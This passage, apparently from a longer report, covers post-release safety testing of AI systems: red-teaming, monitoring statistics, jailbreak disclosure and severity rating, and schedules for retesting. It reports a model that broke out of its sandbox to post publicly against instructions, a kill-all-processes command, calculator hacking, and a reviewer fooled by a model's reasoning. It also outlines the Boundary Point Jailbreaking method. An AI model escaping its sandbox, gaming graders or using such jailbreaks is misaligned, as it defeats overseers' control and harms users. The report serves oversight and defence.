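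Many safeguards outside the main model are also AI models and can make similar mistakes. Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three main incidents and found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three and auto mode would have blocked two. A new system that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A spending cap can't fail in this way because it applies regardless of the model's reasoning.

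Strict limits also make an agent less useful. With a cap of $500 a day, the assistant can't pay a genuine invoice for $2,000, so someone may raise the cap to $5,000. That raises the most the company can lose in a year from $182,500 to more than $1.8 million, even though the model and its tools haven't changed.

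## How to keep testing a system after release

Attacks, uses, models and tools keep changing after release, so a developer has to keep testing a system for as long as people use it. This is usually called continuous evaluation. It has five main parts, and each can miss failures that another would catch.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | A changed system and a stored set of tests | A list of behaviours that got worse | It covers only problems that somebody has already thought of |
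| Standing red team | The current system, with people or programs attacking it | New bypasses and the effort each one took | The testers share habits or lack the newest techniques |
| Monitoring | Real conversations and agents' actions | Failures in actual use and estimates of how common they are | Some traffic goes unwatched, and detectors miss unfamiliar failures |
| Bug bounties and outside reports | Bypasses that outsiders find | Confirmed bypasses, ranked by severity | Outsiders have no channel, reject its terms or flood it with poor reports |
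| Incident review | Records of something that went wrong | A cause, a fix and a new test | The new test fits one incident too closely |

### From old tests to new ones

A testing program can run a regression suite after every change, but good scores mean less if the prompts have appeared online, because they can end up in the training data of later models. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. A developer can check for this by keeping some tests private. If a model fails on 0.5% of the old prompts but on 3% of new ones of the same kind, the old prompts understate its failure rate by a factor of six.

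A red team has to keep working because attack methods improve. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming had found no universal jailbreak in its latest defences. A month later, AISI introduced a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Attackers usually learn little from a refusal, because it doesn't show how close they came. AISI's method adds random noise to harmful prompts until some get through, and uses the share that gets through as a score. It then improves the attack while gradually removing the noise, until the attack works without it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, argues that this method made jailbreaks easier to find. Public contests can add to a company's own red-teaming. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading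 companies' models.

Monitoring can show whether the tests before release were accurate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then applied the same graders to real conversations after release. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

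OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one of the incidents that led the company to pause its long-running model. The model was competing in a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the challenge's rules called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it.

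OpenAI also did more than turn such failures into new tests. Before letting staff use the model again, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One missed case was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out before it ran. Its severity depends on whether one rates what happened or what could have happened. The replays covered only known kinds of misbehaviour, so they are weak evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

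### How long a rare failure stays hidden

A company with a popular product can't closely review every conversation, but it can audit a random sample. Suppose it audits 10,000 conversations a week for a failure that occurs once in 100,000. It will find an average of 0.1 cases a week, so the expected wait for the first case is ten weeks. In general:

expected wait in weeks = 1 / (*n* · *p* · *s*)

Here *n* is the number of conversations audited each week, *p* is the failure rate and *s* is the chance that the reviewer recognises a failure. The expected wait is ten weeks if the reviewer recognises every failure, and 20 weeks if the reviewer misses half of them.

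The wait may be much longer than ten weeks. Even a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of finding nothing in that time, and needs 30 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. A product with a million conversations a day would have about 700 failures in the first ten weeks. If the reviewer wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, staff will also have to check about 100 false alarms for each real failure.

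Choosing conversations well can shorten the wait. OpenAI has developed a method called LASER, in which simple classifiers pick out conversations for a reasoning model to review. Suppose a classifier picks 9,000 of the 10,000 conversations, the other 1,000 are chosen at random, and the failure is 20 times as common among the 9,000 as in general. The expected wait then falls from ten weeks to about four days. But if the classifier never picks a certain kind of failure, that failure can only turn up among the 1,000 random conversations, and the expected wait rises to 100 weeks. The developer therefore has to decide how much of the sample to set aside for failures it doesn't yet know how to look for.

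Random sampling finds attackers who use a jailbreak often much sooner than those who use it rarely. On a product with 7 million conversations a week, a weekly random sample of 10,000 will contain about ten attacks from someone who uses a jailbreak 1,000 times a day. If the attacker uses it only ten times a week, an attack will take 70 weeks on average to appear in a sample.

The OpenAI researchers set out to test whether GPT-5.4 showed any new kind of misbehaviour in at least 0.003% of cases. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high takes about 100,000 conversations with no such misbehaviour. A failure slightly rarer than this could still occur nearly 30 times a day in a product with a million daily conversations.

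### Checking every week without constant false alarms

A developer who tests every week will sometimes see an apparent problem by chance. If a finding still holds and each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over 52 independent tests is 93%. Pooling all the data so far and testing the total each week doesn't solve the problem. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test as data come in is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

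Testing by betting avoids this. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each new result, bets that the finding no longer holds. The tester sets the odds so that they can't expect to make money if the finding holds, so a large profit is evidence against it. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, if the finding holds, the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check as often as they like and raise the alarm at $20.

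For example, suppose the finding is that a system fails on at most 1% of prompts, and the tester bets that the true rate is 2%. Each failure doubles the tester's money, because a failure is twice as likely at a rate of 2% as at 1%. Each success multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is:

0.01 · 2 + 0.99 · (0.98/0.99) = 1

The tester's money therefore doesn't grow on average. If the true rate has risen to 2%, the alarm goes off after roughly 830 prompts on average, compared with about 300 at a rate of 3% and about 130 at 5%.

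This test is slow to detect a problem that begins after a long run without failures. After 300 prompts without a failure, the tester has only about five cents left and must multiply it about 420 times to reach $20. The tester can start again with a new dollar every month, but the chance of at least one false alarm across twelve such tests could be as high as 46%. Raising the alarm level to $240 brings that chance back to at most 5%, though each alarm then takes about 75% more prompts. Each test also needs fresh prompts, since repeating the same ones adds little new evidence.

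In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) use betting to compare two versions of a model. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a program scores each answer, for example on toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier scores and bets on how the two versions will differ next. The tester can set a tolerance so that small changes don't raise an alarm.

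To try this out, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models, saving ten altered versions of each. With Llama-3-8B, the test used up to 2,000 prompts and detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes, and false alarms stayed below 5%. But such a test detects changes only in the behaviour it scores, so a test that scores toxicity would probably have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy. It also needs answers from the old version, which an outside auditor may have to save before the provider withdraws that version.

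Red-teamers create a different statistical problem because they choose each attack based on what has worked so far. Zhou and colleagues adapted betting to this kind of search. The tester picks a group of inputs, bets that the system performs below a set standard on it, and can switch groups at any time. In their experiments, this sometimes led to a sound conclusion after only 20 observations. Proving that a system has a weakness is easier than proving that it has none. Passing such an audit certifies the system only if the tester's strategy would eventually have found any weakness affecting a sizeable group of inputs.

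### Where outsiders can report a jailbreak

Outsiders sometimes find bypasses that AI companies' own testers missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave examined how an outsider could report such a bypass. Both write partly from experience, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies.

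| Company | What it accepted in August 2026 | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, through a bug bounty | Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
| Anthropic, cyber | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, without pay or an NDA; researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing, and can tell other companies |
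| OpenAI | Jailbreaks about the same weapons, through a bug bounty | Researchers must apply and sign an NDA covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback on individual answers, or a legal complaint | No way to describe the method and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Emails to a safety address | No stated process |
| Meta | No jailbreaks | Its vulnerability programme excludes them |

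In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, it is unclear whether a researcher who has signed one company's NDA may warn the others. Some people refuse to sign NDAs and instead publish their jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can use them before any company has a fix.

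Companies also judge for themselves how serious a report is, often by criteria they don't publish. They have an incentive to rate reports low, because a universal jailbreak undermines the claim that a model withstood outside testing. In Gleave's experience, companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to act on them.

In ordinary software security, people who find a flaw usually keep it secret for only a limited time. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's limit for serious software flaws from 90 days to 30, and for all others to 45. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, applies a similar rule to the most severe jailbreaks in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It generally publishes within 60 days of telling the developer, unless the developer is making a good-faith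 effort to fix the problem and both sides agree to wait. But Transluce acknowledges that an NDA signed in return for special access may prevent it from following this policy.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to narrow their NDAs, publish their grading criteria and accept reports all year. They also propose an independent body to grade each jailbreak, alert every affected company and publish how long repairs take. It would resemble CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though it still depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

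A reporting channel open to everyone can attract too many reports. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub ended up with separate public and private schemes. An AI company could face the same problem, especially if it pays well. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) shows how large the rewards for exceptional security findings have become.

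### How to rate a jailbreak

If a company receives many reports, it has to decide which to deal with first. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is when it helps with hacking. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

A jailbreak's rating depends on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and breadth is how many kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain it. Adding up the four scores gives a provisional level, which the company can raise but not lower. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest level regardless of the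 other criteria.

A jailbreak's severity rating can fall over time. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw, in December 2021, when no other tool could. It would have been serious then, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating.

Anthropic drafted the scale after its dispute with the US government, and the scale favours its side of the argument, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found in Amazon's report. But CNAS had proposed four criteria a few days earlier, and they also treat a jailbreak as less severe if it unlocks only abilities that people can already get elsewhere. CNAS also considers whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in longer conversations and long tasks by agents, a criterion with no direct equivalent in Anthropic's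 draft. CNAS wants US government agencies to reproduce and rate jailbreaks too, so the rating would no longer depend on the developer alone.

### Why developers keep jailbreaks secret

While a jailbreak still works, publishing it would help people misuse the model. Fixing it may also take a long time, because some jailbreaks exploit a basic ability of the model. Google doesn't think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, citing methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

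Some details, such as instructions for making a weapon, remain dangerous after a fix, and a prompt that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model or on an open-weight model that nobody can patch. Secrecy can also keep tests useful. Transluce may hold back some of its attack prompts to check later whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the examples it had seen.

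These are good reasons to withhold a working prompt, but they don't justify a permanent ban on revealing that a jailbreak existed or how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies also want to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits, since a written record of a known weakness could help someone prove negligence. They infer this mainly from the companies' incentives.

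Secrecy can lower a jailbreak's rating on Anthropic's draft scale, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability. The lower rating is a reasonable estimate of the immediate danger, but it becomes wrong once an attacker independently finds the same technique.

OpenAI has become more open about misbehaviour that no attacker provoked. In September 2026, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a process for investigating and disclosing such cases, along with six reports.

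### What monitors and outside testers can't reach

Privacy limits what even the developer can study. OpenAI's research on simulated deployment used about 1.3 million conversations, all from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, the company's coding product and all API traffic. The measured rates may therefore be a poor guide for a hospital or bank that builds its own product on the model.

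Incomplete monitoring also makes failures harder to find. If a company monitors half of its traffic and failures are equally common in both halves, the expected wait to find the first one doubles. If failures occur only in the unmonitored half, monitoring will never find them. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) identified gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents up to July 21, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI told METR, which published the findings, that it has since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

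Outside testers are short of time and computing power. Some told Axios in July 2026 that companies now give them days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. A tester limited to 2,000 requests a day would need about 19 days to compare two versions of a model across ten kinds of harm, using roughly 19,000 prompts per version.

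Harder tests also cost more. The testing company EquiStamp received a request for a harder hacking benchmark that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

AI companies choose whether to give testers access before release, so testers "have to stay on their good side", said Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher. Chan attributes the short testing periods and limited access to this dependence. Once a product is public, outsiders can test it without a deadline or an invitation. But trying to get harmful answers from it violates the companies' usage policies, and researchers can't be sure that promises of legal protection for security research cover jailbreaks.

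## When a finding should expire and what should trigger a new test

Even if a company keeps testing a system after release, it has to decide how long it can rely on its older findings. Re-certification is a new decision, based on fresh evidence, that the system may stay in use. A company can schedule it at regular intervals, after any event on a set list, or according to how quickly its past findings have become unreliable.

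| Rule | When to test again | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Every 90 days, for example | Anything that breaks a finding between two tests |
| Named event | After a model update, a new tool or an incident | New attacks, gradual drift and changes that nobody reports |
| Measured decline | When past data suggest that confidence has fallen to a set limit | Sudden breaks, and causes too new to appear in past data |

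### What each rule misses

A fixed interval between tests is easy to plan and leaves little room for dispute. Srivastava proposes a maximum of 90 days for systems that could do serious harm and whose controls are weak or unproven, rising to 365 days for the least dangerous systems. These figures are illustrative defaults for each organisation to adjust. If a finding stops being true at a random time between tests, a company that tests every 90 days will keep relying on it for 45 days on average.

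Ninety days is also long compared with the time between model releases. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 came 84 days after the launch of Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 followed ten weeks later. If Anthropic had counted 90 days from each release, the period would never have ended while the model was still its newest.

A trigger is an event, named in advance, that requires someone to review or repeat a test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI in robots, lists fine-tuning, software updates, replaced sensors, new tools, new users, incidents and newly discovered hazards as triggers. It recommends a targeted test after a minor change, and re-evaluating the whole system after a change to the robot's physical abilities or core behaviour. A chatbot's developer could add the publication of a new attack method, such as AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, but would need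 someone to watch for new methods.

A rule that requires a new test after a certain event works only if someone learns of the event. When 370 tool servers moved to a different host under the same name, their users got no notice, so a rule to retest when tools change would not have prompted a test.

An assumption can also fail without any event. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, gives the example of ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Engineers can prove that its neural network matches a reference table of manoeuvres, but the table assumes perfect sensors and cooperative aircraft. If those assumptions fail, the assurance fails too, even if the network still matches the table. Zietsman therefore suggests listing assumptions as a third kind of trigger, alongside dates and events, though this idea is less developed. In Anthropic's hacking exercises,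 the assumption that the test machines had no internet access would have belonged on such a list.

Small changes can add up without any of them triggering a test. Srivastava's method doesn't model this and leaves each organisation to set its own limit on accumulated changes.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can also miss a gradual rise in failures. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* recommends comparing each new configuration with the previous one, using dated evidence that people can trace back to earlier versions. If each version is allowed to fail up to one percentage point more often than the last, ten updates could raise the failure rate from 2% to 12% while passing every comparison. The developer can avoid this by also comparing each version with the one it originally approved.

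Srivastava and Sah prefer to base the interval on the measured rate of decline. They expect evidence about a stable classifier in a steady setting to last years, and evidence about an AI agent in a changing market to last weeks. A company has to repeat the same test several times to measure this rate, so it needs to start with a fixed schedule.

### Calculating an interval

Suppose confidence in a finding starts at 0.95 and halves every *h* months, and the company wants it to stay above 0.80. Under the simple exponential model, which wrongly lets confidence run down to zero, the company has to test again after:

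*t* = *h* · log₂(0.95/0.80) ≈ 0.25*h*

This gives an interval of 1.5 months for a half-life of 6 months, and 6 months for a half-life of 24 months. If confidence instead falls towards a no-evidence level of 0.30, the intervals are 2.3 and 9.1 months.

The limit that the company chooses matters as much as the half-life. The table shows the interval in months for three different limits.

| Half-life of confidence | Limit of 0.90 | Limit of 0.80 | Limit of 0.70 |
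|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 12 months | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 24 months | 1.9 | 6.0 | 10.6 |

Srivastava and Sah want organisations to set the limit in advance, and to set it higher where a wrong decision could kill people. A company that chose the limit after seeing the table could pick one that fitted its existing schedule.

An error in the half-life can make the testing interval useless. Suppose a company believes that the half-life is 24 months when it is really six. It tests every six months to keep confidence from falling below its limit of 0.80, but confidence falls to 0.48 before each test and is below the limit three-quarters of the time. Believing that the half-life is six months when it is really 24 is safer but more expensive. The company would test eight times a year instead of twice, although confidence would still be 0.91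 when each test was due.

Estimating the half-life accurately takes a lot of data. Suppose a company follows 20 findings for an average of ten months each, and four of them lapse. The estimated rate is 4/200, or 0.02 per month, which implies a half-life of 35 months and a new test every 8.6 months. But with only four lapses, the 95% confidence interval for the rate corresponds to a time between tests of anywhere from 3 to 32 months. With ten times as much data and the same rate, that range would narrow to between 6 and 12 months.

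Testers can also easily use the wrong half-life. The share of jailbreaks caught by the detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* had a half-life of about 114 months. With that figure, the formula would schedule a new test every 28 months, but the detector's misses had multiplied within nine months. The formula should instead use the half-life of confidence in a particular finding, such as "the detector misses fewer than 1% of jailbreaks", which nobody has measured well for current AI systems.

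Few researchers study when safety findings should expire or be tested again. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on testing AI agents and related systems by the problem they addressed. Only 14 papers, or 5.3%, dealt mainly with whether results stay valid over a system's life, compared with 105 on how agents behave. The search was unlikely to have missed the subject entirely, because its largest query included the word "drift". But a single reviewer selected the papers, IEEE Xplore supplied half of the records found in only one database, and the study counts papers without judging their quality. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) still leaves rules for updating evidence after release to future work.

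### Using the three rules together

Since the rules miss different changes, a company can use all of them and test again as soon as any one requires it. Event triggers then cover the changes the company can see, and the interval only has to cover the rest.

In the earlier invented example, updates and new tools ended findings at a combined rate of 0.08 per month, and attacks and changes in use at another 0.08. A company that tested only on a fixed schedule would have to test every 1.1 months to keep its confidence above 0.80. If it also tested after every update and new tool, it could schedule the other tests 2.1 months apart.

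A maximum interval between tests also limits the damage from a badly measured half-life. The company that mistook a half-life of six months for one of 24 months would have tested every six months, and its confidence would have fallen to 0.48 before the next test. With a maximum interval of three months, it would have fallen to 0.67. That is still below the limit, but the company would discover its mistake sooner.

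### The Evidence Validity Register

A company with hundreds of findings can't repeat every test after every change. Srivastava's R-BED method therefore includes an Evidence Validity Register, which lists what each piece of evidence depends on.

Each entry names the claim, the test that supports it, the date, the exact configuration and conditions of the test, the remaining uncertainty, and a person responsible. It also gives a date by which somebody must review the evidence and, optionally, a date on which it expires. Finally, it lists the components that the evidence depends on, such as the model, system prompt, tools, permissions, memory or safeguards, and how strongly it depends on each. When a component changes, the company looks up the consequence:

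| How strongly the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Void |
| Moderately | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. If the table calls for a retest, the company may keep running the system on the old evidence until a stated deadline, but may not use that evidence to justify giving the system more powers. If evidence becomes void, the claim it supported is unresolved again. In the last two cases, whoever decided to use the system has to reconsider that decision if it relied on the evidence in question.

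### An email assistant gains a payment tool

Suppose a company has tested an assistant that reads and sends email, and now wants it to pay bills. The company records this as a major change to the assistant's tools and sorts four of its existing findings:

| Existing finding | How strongly it depends on the tools | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The mail server sends at most 50 of the assistant's emails an hour, whatever the model requests | Not at all | No effect |
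| The assistant refuses 99% of harmful requests | Slightly | Review |
| Fewer than 1% of malicious emails get the assistant to leak a document | Moderately | Retest |
| A malicious email can cause nothing worse than a leak | Critically | Void |

Adding a payment tool to the assistant affects each finding differently. The limit on outgoing mail still holds because it is part of ordinary software that the payment tool doesn't touch. For the finding about refusals, a reviewer might ask whether the test included requests to commit payment fraud. The company has to repeat the leak test because the assistant now has another tool to choose from and another way to send information out. The last finding no longer holds because it was true only while the assistant had no access to money.

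Adding a tool often means adding instructions to the system prompt, which is a separate change. Fable 5.1 refused much less reliably without a system prompt, so the company might reasonably decide that refusals depend critically on the prompt. Even a minor edit would then require retesting refusals, and the company should follow the stricter of the two results.

The company also needs evidence for new claims, such as that nobody can use the assistant to make an unauthorised payment. Srivastava gives the invented example of a customer service agent that can issue refunds. Malicious notes lead the agent to request an excessive refund in 3 of 20 trials. None of 25 forced attempts to complete such a refund succeeds, but with so few trials the true success rate could be as high as 13.7%. The company had set a limit of 10%, so the claim remains unresolved.

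The company then adds a check on the payment server, and an independent reviewer makes 60 more attempts. The attacks still fool the model, but none of the refunds goes through, so the upper bound falls to 6.0%. Even then, the company runs only a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, because it has no evidence yet from real use.

### Where the register can go wrong

The results are only as reliable as the list of dependencies. If an entry lists none, Srivastava requires a retest after any change larger than a patch. An incomplete list is more dangerous, because a change to a missing component appears not to affect the finding. For example, someone recording Gray Swan's coding test under the name Fable 5.1 could easily have left out Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model that answered most of the requests when the probes were off.

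Whoever decides how large a change is also has a lot of influence over whether there is a retest. Fable 5.1 was a minor update by its version number, but Franco's results suggest it was easier to jailbreak by persuasion than Fable 5. As a minor update, it would have called for a review rather than a retest of evidence that depended only moderately on the model.

Nobody has validated the register. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for future studies of R-BED, including whether teams can keep the records at an acceptable cost, and has tested none of them. The public software for R-BED doesn't yet include the register, and a separate script demonstrates it only on the invented refund agent.

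Many existing findings would also be hard to enter. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and developers gave none. Developers may have the missing details, but their customers can't check whether a change affects a result without knowing how it was produced.

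Warnings about a model's weaknesses can go out of date too. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes rules that a developer wrote for coding agents after the agents made mistakes. When the developer replayed four failures on a newer model, three didn't recur, with or without the rules. This is weak evidence because each condition had only three runs, and a model that fails 60% of the time would still pass all three about 6% of the time. The study recommends recording which model prompted each rule and when to test again, so that people can remove rules they no longer need.

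### What aviation requires after a change

Aviation has had a standard for this kind of decision since 2011. DO-330 covers the software tools that engineers use to build or check aircraft software. If engineers want to rely on a tool without checking its output by hand, they have to qualify it, meaning that they show it works as they need it to. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains what happens when they want to use a qualified tool again:

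- If the tool, its requirements and its environment are all the same, they can rely on the earlier qualification.
- If only the environment has changed, for example because of a workstation upgrade, they have to show that the tool's tests still represent the conditions in which it runs.
- If the tool itself has changed, they have to analyse the effects and repeat the checks that the change could have affected.

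According to Zietsman, the earlier qualification lapses unless the applicant, the company that wants approval, shows that the new environment is equivalent. Even a change that looks small matters if it affects what engineers rely on the tool to do. Under similar guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the applicant analyses what a change to aircraft software affects and then repeats the necessary checks.

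By contrast, AI companies usually assume that a deployment remains valid until something goes wrong, according to Zietsman. Under aviation's rule, before connecting the payment tool, the company with the email assistant would have to show that its finding about leaks still held. If it couldn't, it would have to test again, even if nobody had seen a problem.

### Objections to the aviation precedent

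AI systems are harder to check than conventional aircraft software. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that engineers can check deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, against precise requirements. After a workstation upgrade, they can rerun the tests and look for any difference in the output. With a language model, a developer has to compare failure rates, which can take thousands of prompts per version.

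*Bounding the Black Box* also reports that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, the related standard for aircraft software. The record is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the rules about changes contributed. It leaves out cases where software met its specification but the specification was dangerous, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

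Aviation's procedures also assume a slower pace than machine learning's. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) contrasts aviation's fixed stages, each with its own documents, with machine learning, where developers repeatedly adjust a model as they get new data. People in aviation, too, disagree about which changes are large enough to matter. In a report to the FAA, a committee asked for a more objective way to decide when a change to an aircraft is "substantial".

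A more basic problem is that DO-330 requires no new qualification if nothing has changed. That makes sense for a program that checks code, because nobody is trying to defeat it. But new attacks can overturn a finding about an unchanged AI system, so a company that copied the aviation rule would still need to set a maximum interval and test regularly with current attacks.

Customers of AI companies may not be able to meet the burden of proof either. Pothon considers it an advantage of DO-330 that a tool's users can assess a change in their own environment without the developer's help. But a company that builds a product on a hosted model often can't see that the provider has changed a classifier, so it can't show that the change is harmless. The provider would have to announce such changes or supply the evidence itself.

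Zietsman applies aviation's rules to the documents that govern AI systems, such as system prompts and company policies, while accepting that the rules don't work for AI models as a whole. These documents could state when they expire and what should trigger a review, but none of the 34 that Zietsman examined did so. Zietsman designed the scoring method, but five AI raters all reached the same result on this point. An expiry date in a system prompt gives somebody a reason to check, but it doesn't make the model behave better.

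Aviation regulators are working out how to deal with AI. EASA (2026), the European regulator, describes its approach as based on risk and covering a system's whole life. The burden of proof is the part of the aviation precedent that carries over best to AI, because it doesn't depend on the software being predictable. A company can apply it with statistical evidence, as long as it decides in advance how much evidence is enough.

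### What frequent retesting costs

A rule that requires a full round of tests before every change would also delay urgent security fixes. If an attacker uses a jailbreak successfully 1,000 times a day and a full round takes two weeks, waiting for the results would allow 14,000 more successful attacks. OpenAI could not have repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day under that rule.

A company could instead release an urgent fix after a short test and finish the remaining tests by a deadline. Srivastava's retest category allows this because the old evidence can justify letting the system keep its existing powers in the meantime. The short test still has to cover side effects. For example, Anthropic's classifier against hacking misuse made prompt injection easier.

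The expense depends mostly on how much of the work needs people. Repeating Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of attacks on Fable 5.1 every six months would take about 150 hours a year, and every month and a half about 590, for one version of one model. In aviation, Kumar, Eswaran and colleagues (2022) warn in *OS and Platform Independent Tool Qualification in Safety Critical Systems* that analysing a change and requalifying a tool can cost more than the system engineers are building with it. They propose ways to avoid that work, so they have some reason to emphasise its cost.

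A company can weigh the price of testing against the harm of relying on a finding that no longer holds. Let *c* be the cost of a round of tests, *λ* the monthly rate at which the finding lapses unnoticed, *d* the harm for each month that a lapse continues, and *T* the number of months between tests. A lapse continues for about *T*/2 months on average before the next test, so as long as lapses are fairly rare, the total monthly cost is roughly:

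*c*/*T* + *dλT*/2

The cost is lowest when the two terms are equal:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*λd*))

Suppose a round of tests costs $50,000, the finding lapses at a rate of 0.08 per month, and an undetected lapse does $200,000 of harm a month. The company should then test every 2.5 months, at a total cost of about $40,000 a month. Because the testing interval depends on the square root of the rate, a mistake in the rate matters less than it did in the calculation based on a confidence limit. If the company estimates the rate four times too high or too low, it will test twice or half as often as it should, and the cost will rise to about $50,000 a month.

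This calculation requires putting a price on the harm, which is reasonable for mistaken refunds but not for help with a biological weapon. Srivastava's method doesn't convert injuries or deaths into money. For such dangers, a company has to choose a minimum level of confidence and accept the cost of staying above it.

Frequent reviews can also become a formality. Suppose a register holds 200 findings, the company makes ten changes a week, and each change requires a review of 5% of the findings. At 20 minutes each, those 100 weekly reviews would take 33 hours, nearly a full-time job, and almost all would end in approval. The reviewer may soon start approving changes without reading the evidence.

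Srivastava treats very quick reviews with almost no rejections as a warning sign, and suggests testing the reviewers by planting known errors among the real cases. The company also has to count how often they reject sound changes, since a reviewer who blocked everything would catch every planted error. If the reviewers miss too many errors, the company can reduce the number of reviews, spending less time on findings where a mistake would do little harm.

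## What laws and company policies require after release

Several laws and company policies require AI developers to review their systems after release. Most of these rules specify when a developer must update a report or disclose an incident, but let the developer choose which tests to repeat.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT.

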